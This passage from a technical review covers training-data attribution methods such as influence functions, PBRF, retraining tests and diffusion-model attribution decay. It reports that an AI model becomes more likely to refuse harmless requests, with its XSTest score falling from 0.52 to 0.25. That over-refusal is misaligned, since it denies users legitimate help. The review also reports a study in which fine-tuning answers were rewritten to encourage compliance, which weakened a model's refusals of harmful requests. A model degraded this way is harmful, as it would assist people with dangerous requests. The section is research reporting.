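A small constant may not be enough to offset negative curvature. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most negative curvature in its image classifier was about −5, while the regularisation was around $10^{-4}$. Researchers therefore often use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and add damping. Recent examples include *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) and *Steering by Influence* (2026).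 As Geertsema and Geertsema point out, this substitute drops the curvature of the model's outputs, which the true Hessian weights by the model's errors.

### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues split the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting values and retraining from the trained parameters.
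2. The proximity gap comes from adding the damping penalty.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with one that the current parameters already minimise.
4. The linearisation error comes from replacing the resulting change with a first-order estimate.
5. The solver error comes from computing that estimate approximately, for instance with LiSSA.

They call the first three "gaps" because each is the difference between the correct answers to two different questions. Only the last two are errors in the calculation.

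After the first three changes, the target is what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, and $f(\theta,x_i)$ the network's output for training input $x_i$. The PBRF for removing example $z$ gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\frac1n L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

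The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output $y$ lies above a straight-line prediction from the old output $y^s$:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

It is zero when the output stays the same, and never negative if the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. For these two losses, the first term amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third is the damping penalty.

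The PBRF describes how the model would change if we trained it to do slightly worse on one training example while keeping its outputs and parameters close to their current values.

In the example where training stopped at 3, the first term uses 3 as the target for every training value. Without damping, the PBRF for removing one copy of 10 moves $\theta$ from 3 to 2.98246, a shift of −0.01754. The influence estimate is almost identical, at −0.0175, but actual retraining moves $\theta$ upwards.

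### How closely the estimates match it

To measure the five parts, Bae, Ng and colleagues removed 20 random training examples from each dataset, one at a time, and solved every intermediate problem by further training. They then compared the networks' outputs on the training data. The table gives average distances for some of their models. Distances are comparable only within a row, because the models have different kinds of output.

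| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer language model | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

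The three gaps account for most of the difference in every neural network tested. The calculation errors are tiny for the image models but noticeable for the language model. For logistic regression, which was trained to convergence with a penalty on large parameters, all five parts round to zero.

Bae, Ng and colleagues also compared predicted changes in test loss. For five networks trained on MNIST digits, influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower in some cases, and only 0.52 for one network.

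The estimate and the PBRF match closely partly because they use the same starting point and damping. The match shows that the first-order approximation is good enough when a single example is removed, but not that the PBRF is what a user wants to know.

In a further, less circular test, the researchers continued training twice from the same parameters, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. Taking the difference cancels much of the effect of longer training, and the test involves no damping penalty. On four datasets, the correlations with influence estimates were between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single continued run. Much of the mismatch between influence estimates and continued training therefore comes from the extra training.

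Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and a stronger penalty on large parameters reduced all five parts. Stronger damping reduced both calculation errors but widened the proximity gap, moving what is estimated further from the original question.

### Why predicted effects fade

Two training runs that differ in the weight of one example can drift apart, even if they start from the same parameters and make the same random choices. As in the unrolling formula, each training step multiplies an existing difference by $I-\eta H$, so negative curvature enlarges it. With a constant curvature of −5 and a learning rate of 0.01, for example, the difference grows by 5% per step and is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. A first-order estimate is accurate only while the difference is small.

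Schioppa and colleagues prove a general limit on this drift. If $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps and $\varepsilon$ is the change in weight, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

$$C\varepsilon S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big)$$

where $C$ bounds how much the change in weight alters the gradients, and $A$ bounds how quickly the losses and gradients change with the parameters. This is only an upper bound, so it allows exponential drift but does not prove that it occurs.

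To test this, they gave extra weight to 16 training examples and continued training two models with all randomness fixed. The models were BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images. In both, the distance from the original run grew exponentially with $S$, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Schioppa and colleagues also reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in loss on 16 test examples with the actual changes after each step. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effects of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them.

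Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reach an apparently opposite result. They prove, without assuming a convex loss, that the derivative obtained by following an example through training approaches the influence formula as training continues, apart from a component in flat directions. In a regression task, the correlation between the two sets of predictions reached about 90% late in training, and the flat directions barely affected the queries.

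The two results rest on different assumptions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that the learning rate decreases suitably, that the derivative stays bounded, and that training converges to a local minimum. They note that the derivative should diverge if training instead approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. A curvature of −5 suggests that the ResNet was not at a local minimum. Their theorem also concerns an infinitesimal change in weight, whereas Schioppa and colleagues made finite changes and measured the results. Whether predictions fade depends on where and how training ends, and users of large networks will rarely know whether the theorem's assumptions hold.

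### Failure or a different question

One possible conclusion is that influence functions fail at their stated task of predicting the effect of removing an example and retraining. The usual fixes for the Hessian move what influence functions estimate away from that effect, which Sindlinger and colleagues count as a theoretical limitation. On this view, an influence score alone can't support the claim that the post office's network would have read the envelope correctly without the mislabelled 7, or determine how much to pay the owner of a training example for its effect on the model.

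Influence functions remain useful in two cases. They are reliable for strongly convex models trained to convergence on enough data, including a regularised final layer on top of a fixed embedding. Researchers can also use them to shortlist examples to remove in a retraining experiment, although the shortlist is not guaranteed to contain the right ones.

Bae, Ng and colleagues conclude instead that the estimates accurately measure a different quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original derivation. On this view, people can still use influence functions to find training examples that strongly affect the current model or that were hard for it to fit.

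For instance, Bae, Ng and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images and ranked all the images by self-influence. The 20% ranked highest by the PBRF contained over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions also did much better than checking images at random. This task doesn't require an accurate prediction of retraining, because a person looks at each label before correcting it.

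Influence estimates can also still help correct a model's errors through brief fine-tuning. Schioppa and colleagues took test examples that a model had misclassified, found the 50 training examples that most supported each error, and changed their labels to the correct answer for the test example. They then fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. On film reviews, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples from the same class. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average. Many of the original labels may have been right, so the method edits the model but does not repair the data.

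The second interpretation describes the mathematics better, but it does not support causal claims about training. Example B was the only reason the two-parameter model predicted 1 instead of 2, yet its influence score and PBRF effect are both zero because the trained model already fits it perfectly. Someone looking for the source of a prediction could therefore estimate PBRF effects accurately and still miss the example responsible.

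### Why group effects are not sums

Now suppose the two-parameter model trains on A and two copies of B. Removing either copy alone has no effect, even after retraining from scratch, because the other copy still forces $b$ to equal 1. Each copy's leave-one-out effect is therefore exactly zero, but removing both changes the prediction from 1 to 2.

More accurate estimates cannot solve this problem, because the correct estimate for each copy is zero. If the post office had scanned the mislabelled 7 twice, a clerk who tested one image at a time might wrongly clear both copies.

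Bai and Zhi (2026) generalise the argument in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* In their model, the data consist of groups of interchangeable examples, and the error rises only when a group has no members left. If every group has at least two members, every leave-one-out value is zero, even if losing a whole group would greatly increase the error. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with a small classifier, where the only point with a non-zero value is the one alone in its cluster.

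The Shapley value avoids this by averaging an example's effect over every order of adding examples to the training set. In Bai and Zhi's model, it divides a group's value equally among its members, so each of two duplicates gets half. Computing it exactly would require retraining on every subset.

Influence functions add a separate problem, because the usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation, not from retraining. For example, the mean of the training set 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 is 5.2. The formula predicts that removing one 10 will shift the mean by −0.96, and that removing both will shift it by −1.92. Removing both actually lowers the mean to 2, a shift of −3.2.

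*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports the same tendency in experiments on many kinds of groups. The sums correlated well with the actual effects but consistently underestimated them. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that neither pattern has to hold in general. When someone adds a group instead of removing it, the sums tend to overestimate the effect, since a second copy of the group contributes less than the first.

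Heo and colleagues propose a correction that includes the curvature of the query's loss, $H_q$:

$$\frac1n\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top u+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u^\top H_q\,u$$

Here $u$ is the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ over the group. The second term contains a contribution from every pair of examples, and this contribution is positive when both examples move the model in directions that affect the query similarly. For the query 2 and the two copies of 10, the plain sum predicts that the loss will fall by 6.14, and the corrected estimate is 4.30. The loss actually falls by 5.12.

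The correction does not change the predicted parameter shift, so it still underestimates how far the mean moves. It also cannot detect the two copies of B, because their gradients are zero and add nothing to either term. An earlier method by Basu and colleagues does correct the parameter shift, but Heo and colleagues note that it performs worse on non-linear models, where the parameters may not change smoothly with the weights.

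## Tests that remove data and retrain the model

Researchers can test an influence score by removing the training example, retraining the model and comparing the actual change in the query's loss with the predicted change. Each test takes another training run, so they usually test only a few examples and queries, and the result can depend heavily on which ones they pick.

### What the tests measure

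Most of these tests report a correlation between predicted and actual changes. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and the Spearman (rank) correlation measures how well their order agrees. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 when the two are unrelated, but neither measures whether the predicted changes are the right size.

Take the training set 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, with the value 2 as the query:

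| Value removed | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 10 | −3.00 | −2.00 |

The rank correlation is exactly 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.98, yet every prediction is off by at least 30%. These predictions are good enough to find the most harmful example, but not to decide how much to pay each example's owner.

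In a large dataset, removing one example can change the loss by less than a different random seed would. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which dates from 2022, therefore tests many examples at once. For one query, researchers compute it as follows:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, each containing, say, 1% of the examples.
2. Predict the effect of removing each subset by adding up the predicted effects of its members.
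3. Retrain the model without each subset and measure the actual change in the query's loss.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes across the subsets.

Researchers then average the result over many queries. They can reuse the same retrained models for every query and attribution method, which makes the linear datamodeling score (LDS) convenient for comparing methods.

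Chen and colleagues show that if the effects of examples simply add up, the Pearson version of the LDS equals the correlation between the estimated and exact scores across the whole training set. A high LDS is therefore evidence that the scores are good overall, but not that the top-ranked example is the right one. The LDS also provides little information about duplicates. A random 1% subset contains both of two given examples only about once in 10,000 draws, so the test rarely covers cases where two examples matter only together.

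The randomness of training limits any such test. Let $f(w)$ be the query's loss after training with example weights $w$, and $\hat f(w)$ the predicted loss. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb E[f(w)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[f(w)]$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The second comes from random starting values and the random order of the data, and no method can predict it from the data alone. Researchers can average over several retrained models to test predictions about what a new model would typically do. Or they can keep all random choices fixed, which makes the second part zero. This tests what one particular model would have done with different data, and the result may not hold for another seed.

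If an estimate closely matches the result of retraining, that is good evidence for a causal claim about the models, examples and queries tested. A poor match is harder to interpret because the estimate may be wrong, the retraining may be too noisy or, as Bae, Ng and colleagues argue, the two may measure different things.

### The first tests

Koh and Liang started with logistic regression, which meets the assumptions of the derivation. They trained a model with 7,840 parameters to classify the ten MNIST digits, using 55,000 images. They then picked a test image that the model misclassified, found the 500 training images with the largest positive or negative influence scores, and retrained the model without each of them in turn. The predicted changes in the loss on the test image closely matched the actual changes.

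"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tested a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image. To make repeated retraining practical, the network had only 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps it had not reached a minimum, and its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions, so the paper added damping of 0.01. Each of the 100 most influential training images was then removed in turn, and training continued from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86.

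In the last test, influence functions at first considerably overestimated the effects of removing training examples. The model was a linear support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-s)$, where $s$ is positive for a correct classification and grows with the model's confidence. The loss falls in a straight line until $s=1$ and is zero from there on, so its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink. The Hessian therefore contains no information about how close an example is to the kink.

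Koh and Liang replaced the hinge loss with a smooth curve:

$$t\,\log\!\big(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\big)$$

For $t=0.001$ this is almost identical to the hinge loss, but its second derivative is 250 at $s=1$ and less than 0.05 at a distance of 0.01. The researchers kept the trained parameters and used the smooth loss only to calculate the scores. The correlation between the predicted changes and the actual changes in the original hinge loss was 0.95 for $t=0.001$ and 0.91 for $t=0.1$. The poor predictions had come from how they calculated the curvature, and a small change to the calculation corrected them.

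### Larger networks

Koh and Liang's only test on a neural network used a very small one. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, examined how far the result extends. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for the top sixth of the training examples.

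For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening the layer from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also reduced it, especially beyond five. Replacing the exact Hessian with LiSSA's approximation made only a small difference, so most of the error in these networks had other causes. Basu and colleagues point to the loss curving more sharply in deeper networks, which makes a first-order estimate less accurate.

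They also repeated Koh and Liang's experiment with a similar convolutional network. With weight decay, the estimates for the 100 most influential training images were again good for most queries, although the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. The estimates were much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile of the influence scores. This may be partly because these images have similar scores, so a little noise can change their order. Whatever the reason, a test on the highest-scoring examples makes the estimates for the rest seem more accurate than they are.

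For larger networks, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest influence. LeNet is a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and VGG and ResNet are much deeper designs. The table gives rank correlations with retraining:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
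|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The decline from the smallest to the largest network is clear, but the smaller differences are not reliable. Each correlation comes from one query and 40 training images, and a correlation of up to about 0.3 could easily arise by chance in a sample that small. Weight decay did not always help, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 had higher correlations without it. Most of the correlations were lower when the query was a test image with a typical loss.

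Basu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, using two random queries. They removed each of the 50 most influential images in turn and trained for two more epochs (passes through the data). All correlations were below 0.15. But when they trained for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of this size can easily hide the effect of one image in 1.2 million, so the test is weak evidence about the influence scores. They suggest removing groups of images instead when the dataset is this large.

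### The dispute over the tests

Epifano and colleagues reply that the test procedure may explain much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different starting values. The curvature increased with the size of the network, as Basu and colleagues had found, but neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the rank correlation. Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests for the effect of size.

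However, Epifano and colleagues computed influence for the last layer only, and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last one is essentially logistic regression, for which influence functions are accurate. An effect of depth would be harder to find there, so their result does not show that Basu and colleagues were wrong about whole networks.

Epifano and colleagues also object to rank correlation. They show two plots that each have a rank correlation of about 0.85. The predicted and actual changes have nearly the same pattern in one plot once both are on the same scale, while the individual values differ widely in the other. This is a good reason to publish the plots, but a method that fails even to put examples in the right order still fails at something users need.

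Their third objection is to starting retraining from the trained parameters, since the model may not stay near its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had compared this shortcut with retraining from scratch and found similar correlations for both. But Bae, Ng and colleagues measured a large gap between the two for several larger networks.

Epifano and colleagues' results for larger networks were also poor. In ten repeats on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. They conclude that, because the tests are flawed, there is no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. For the same reason, the tests can't show that the explanations are accurate either. Anyone who wants to rely on influence scores for a large network would need a better test first.

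### Removing groups

Removing a group of examples usually has a larger effect than removing one, so researchers can measure the effect more reliably. Basu and colleagues accept that influence functions work when the loss is convex, even for groups, and limit their criticism to deep networks.

A second-order correction can reduce the underestimate for groups that Koh and colleagues found in 2019. When both 10s were removed from the set 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, the ordinary formula gave a shift of −1.92 instead of −3.2, because the group provides 40% of the curvature. Adding the next term of the series gives $-1.92\times1.4=-2.69$, which removes about 60% of the error. Epifano and colleagues call the results of an earlier second-order method promising, but note that it takes more computation and that the best group to remove is hard to find.

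Users also tend to ask about different groups of training examples than the random subsets used in LDS tests. *Guda* (2026) examines how image-generating models would change if a whole artistic style or class of object were missing from the training data. Adding up the members' scores fails for such groups because the members affect the model through shared representations. For example, a model may learn the same technique from each of ten woodcuts, so removing nine of them may have little effect as long as the tenth remains. A high LDS for random subsets, whose members may have nothing in common, does not show that a method can predict the effect of removing all the woodcuts.

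### Following the training run

MAGIC, which computes the derivative through the training run exactly, predicts the effect of removing random subsets far better than the usual approximations. Ilyas and Engstrom compared it with TRAK and EK-FAC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. With a random 1% of the images removed, the average LDS was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the better of the other two. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on examples of instructions and answers, and predicted its loss on exam questions. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97 on this task, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

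MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them in the same plot.

These tests kept the starting values and the order of the data fixed. MAGIC uses the details of that specific run, but TRAK and EK-FAC do not, so the comparison favours MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that a perfect method for single models can also predict average behaviour, by averaging its results over several runs. But a method can predict the average perfectly and still be wrong about each model.

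The linear prediction gets worse as more data is removed, as expected of a derivative. Chen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten training runs of a ResNet-9 and 300 retrained models for each removal fraction. MAGIC's average LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5%. The average was above 0.99 for both fractions on a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. That test covered only the fine-tuning, so it did not measure the effect of the text used in earlier training.

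Chen and colleagues' lower-compute methods also rank differently depending on the measure. With 100 backward passes for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, MAGE reproduced the full table of influence scores with a relative error of 16%, compared with 78% for SPELL. Yet with 1% of the images removed, SPELL had the higher LDS, at 0.45 compared with 0.34 for MAGE. Because MAGE gives priority to queries with large scores, it can estimate most of the total influence accurately and still make poor predictions for most queries.

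Deng and colleagues used a more demanding test. They removed one example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and measured the effect on the final loss. They compared an influence formula for plain gradient descent with their own formula for AdamW, the optimiser that had actually trained the models. The table shows the rank correlations for some of their settings:

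| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

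The AdamW formula was better in every setting, and both formulas were more accurate at low learning rates. A first-order estimate makes a small error at each training step, and larger steps cause larger errors. These errors accumulate until the end of training, so estimates are also more accurate for examples that the model saw late. The dependence on learning rate is inconvenient because developers choose the rate to get a good model, not to make attribution easier.

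Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. A user could use such estimates to identify which scores to distrust, which a single average correlation for the whole method doesn't allow.

The low correlations for Llama are compatible with MAGIC's 0.97 for Gemma. Ilyas and Engstrom computed exact derivatives and removed many examples at once. Deng and colleagues used an approximate Hessian and predicted the effect of one example in one step, which is much smaller. Their test is closer to the question of which single example affected an answer.

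### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Developers may care less about small changes in loss than about whether removing influential examples changes how a language model behaves. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent studies in which removing influential examples was little better than removing random ones at changing behavior. The studies are *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and a July 2026 analysis of data filtering by Lee, Rosser and colleagues.

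Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether influence functions select the wrong examples or whether deletion is a weak way to use them. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning examples of four open language models with one to seven billion parameters. Each score estimated an example's effect on the probability of suitable refusals to 300 such questions.

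They selected equal numbers of examples with the most positive and the most negative scores, usually 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after one of these changes:

- deleting the selected examples;
- doubling their weight;
- keeping each instruction but replacing the answer with a refusal;
- keeping each instruction but replacing the answer with one that encourages the model to answer.

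Random examples served as a control for each change. Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had small, unstable effects on how often the models abstained, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the size of the weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers had much stronger effects in the intended direction, and these were larger for influential examples than for random ones.

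A further experiment tested how one of the models handled harmful requests. On one set of these requests, the unmodified model scored 0.79, where a higher score means safer behaviour. Deleting examples or giving them extra weight left the score between 0.76 and 0.79, whichever examples the researchers had selected. Replacing the answers in the most helpful examples with refusals raised the score to 0.88, compared with 0.80 for random examples. Replacing them with answers that encourage compliance lowered it to 0.33, compared with 0.35 for random examples. On this benchmark, selecting examples by influence score helped to strengthen refusals but made almost no difference when weakening them.

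The model's refusals became stronger, but its score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that a model may wrongly refuse, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

The success of rewriting does not confirm the influence scores, because a score predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, not its content. Luo and colleagues make this point and use the scores only to choose which examples to rewrite. Deleting examples or giving them extra weight does test the scores, and they predicted the results poorly. But the test was hard, because the researchers removed 2.5% of the data at once, selected it from the extremes of the ranking, and measured whether the model abstained instead of the probability for which they had computed the scores.

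EK-FAC may also have contributed to the failure, since it was one of the methods that did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Nobody has yet reported whether deleting the examples that MAGIC ranks highest changes a model's behaviour. Until someone tests this, the high LDS values on random subsets do not justify expecting such deletions to remove an unwanted behaviour.

### When no single source matters

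All these tests ask whether a method can find the training examples that matter for a query. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, ask whether any single one does. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their measure is the largest change that anyone could cause in a generated image by leaving out one unit of training data:

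$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\,d(y,y_i')$$

Here $y$ is the original generated image, and $y_i'$ is the image the model would have generated from the same noise and prompt if unit $i$ had been missing from its training data. A unit can be a single image, all images of one person or all works by one artist. The distance $d$ compares the images' pixels or their embeddings. Dai and Gifford call this measure the counterfactual radius. If it is small, no single unit had much effect on the image.

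Calculating the effect of removing each unit of training data directly would require retraining the model once for every unit. Dai and Gifford avoid this with a diffusion ensemble, a set of separately trained diffusion models whose predictions they average at each step. Each unit has a code of zeros and ones that determines which component models train on it. With four components, for example, six units could have the codes 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011.

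The unit with code 1100 trains only the first two components, so switching those off removes its influence completely. Every other unit has a 1 in the third or fourth place, so it still influences the remaining components. Twenty components, with each unit training ten of them, would provide codes for 184,756 units.

The researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and artworks. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. The size of the training set explained 85% of the variation between ensembles for pixel distances and 59% for embeddings (both on logarithmic scales). They found attribution decay for single images, people and artists, but the evidence for artists is the weakest because only two of the ensembles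 used artists as units.

The radius fell as the dataset grew even when Dai and Gifford removed about the same share of images each time, so the fall is not only due to one image being a smaller share of a larger dataset. For this test, they divided the MNIST digits into 96 units, so that leaving one out always removed about 1% of the images (about 3 of 256, or about 85 of 8,192). The radius also fell when they trained on small and large datasets for the same number of epochs, and when the models generated images from text prompts or class labels.

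The ensemble itself could also explain the decay. The original image comes from all the components but the comparison image comes from only some of them, and ensembles trained on small datasets produced blurrier images than ordinary models did. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on 256 or 1,024 digits, leaving out a different image each time. The radius was again smaller for the larger dataset. The ensemble alone is therefore unlikely to cause the decay, but this check covers only simple images and small datasets, and the results for large datasets still depend on ensembles.

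Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels and generated 3,731 images. For 14 of them, removing any one unit left every pixel unchanged.

The researchers also tested the common practice of attributing a generated image to the most similar training image. If that image was responsible, the model should generate something else without it. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to one generated picture was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. The model still generated almost the same picture after they removed all of Jones's works.

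They estimated the rate of such false attributions by taking the share of attributions that stay the same after removing the named unit and dividing it by the share that stay the same after removing a random other unit. If these shares were 60% and 80%, for example, the false attribution rate would be 75%. This rate rose with the size of the dataset. Similarity is therefore weak evidence of a causal effect, especially for large models.

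### What attribution decay implies

These results suggest that, for most images from a large diffusion model, removing any single image, person or artist from the training data would not have substantially changed the output. A more accurate attribution method would not find one that mattered, because the correct leave-one-out effect of every unit is close to zero. Dai and Gifford point out that most attribution methods look successful because their evaluations remove large amounts of influential data. For instance, when the LDS removes 1% of CIFAR-10, it removes 500 images at a time.

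The training data may still have had an effect, because one unit can make up for the removal of another, as with the two copies of example B in the two-parameter model. Dai and Gifford suspect this kind of redundancy here, with the features that matter spread over many images. If so, removing the right group would change the output even though removing any one member would not. Their study does not rule out attributing the output to such groups.

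Dai and Gifford write that unattributability ostensibly refutes the claim that a model had access to a copyrighted work, which is one element in proving infringement. But suppose a training set contains a painting twice, once under the artist's name and once in a poster shop's catalogue. Removing all the images listed under the artist might change nothing, even if the model reproduces the painting. The law professor James Grimmelmann, quoted in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), expects courts will need other ways to assess copying.

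Attribution decay also doesn't show how often large models memorise particular images, because it describes an average trend and individual outputs can be exceptions. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which models trained on about a billion images produced near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. To avoid outputs that depend on a single unit, they suggest generating images until one has a small enough radius, but this requires a model built as an ensemble.

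Removing duplicates from the training data generally reduces memorisation, but Dai and Gifford expect that it could make the remaining images easier to attribute, because each would have fewer substitutes. They also think that attribution decay may occur in other kinds of model, because the redundancy is in the data, but nobody has established whether it occurs in large language models.

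## Tests in which the responsible data are known in advance

Researchers can also test attribution methods on a behaviour whose source they already know. They may corrupt part of the training data, plant examples that teach a new behaviour, or train a second model without the data they believe is responsible. They then check whether the method ranks the responsible examples near the top. This takes far fewer training runs than removing examples one by one, so it is practical for large datasets and many queries.

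A common measure is precision in the top ten, the share of the ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the known set. Suppose the post office deliberately mislabels 20 of its 200 digits, and a method puts six of them in its top ten. The method's precision is 60%, while random picks would average 10%. The measure does not account for the size of the predicted effects. Using it also assumes that the known set caused the behaviour, which someone has to check by training a model without that set.

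### Flipped labels and missing patients

Koh and Liang tested whether influence scores could find wrong labels in a set of 4,147 emails. They switched the labels of a random 10% between spam and legitimate, and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They simulated a person who checks the emails in order of self-influence and corrects any wrong labels. Over 40 repeats with different flipped labels, checking by self-influence repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random.

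Self-influence's advantage over the loss makes sense for this kind of model. A mislabelled email with unusual words may have a low loss because the model can fit it by adjusting the parameters for those words, but the same words can still give it a large self-influence. However, randomly flipped labels are easier to find than many real errors. If the clerks at the post office had labelled every 7 with a short top bar as a 1, the wrong labels would make each other harder to detect, as duplicates do.

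In the other test, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on data from about 20,000 diabetic patients, each described by 127 features, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. A model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test set.

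The model's parameters did not reveal the problem, since 14 other features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. Koh and Liang picked a random child the model had misclassified and calculated influence scores for every training patient. The four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned to hospital harmed the prediction, and the one who had not returned helped it.

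Influence functions suit this case well. Only four of the 20,000 patients provide evidence about the coefficient for children, so the training loss is nearly flat in that direction and the inverse Hessian magnifies the effect of those four. The test also shows a limit of any method that ranks training examples. The errors occurred because 20 children were missing from the data, and no ranking can include them. A developer would have to look at the four children and work out that others were missing.

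### Finding the text that states a fact

Researchers have often used facts to test attribution methods on language models. If a model can complete "The capital of Poland is", the test is whether the method can find the training text that names Warsaw as the capital. Influence methods have done surprisingly badly at this.

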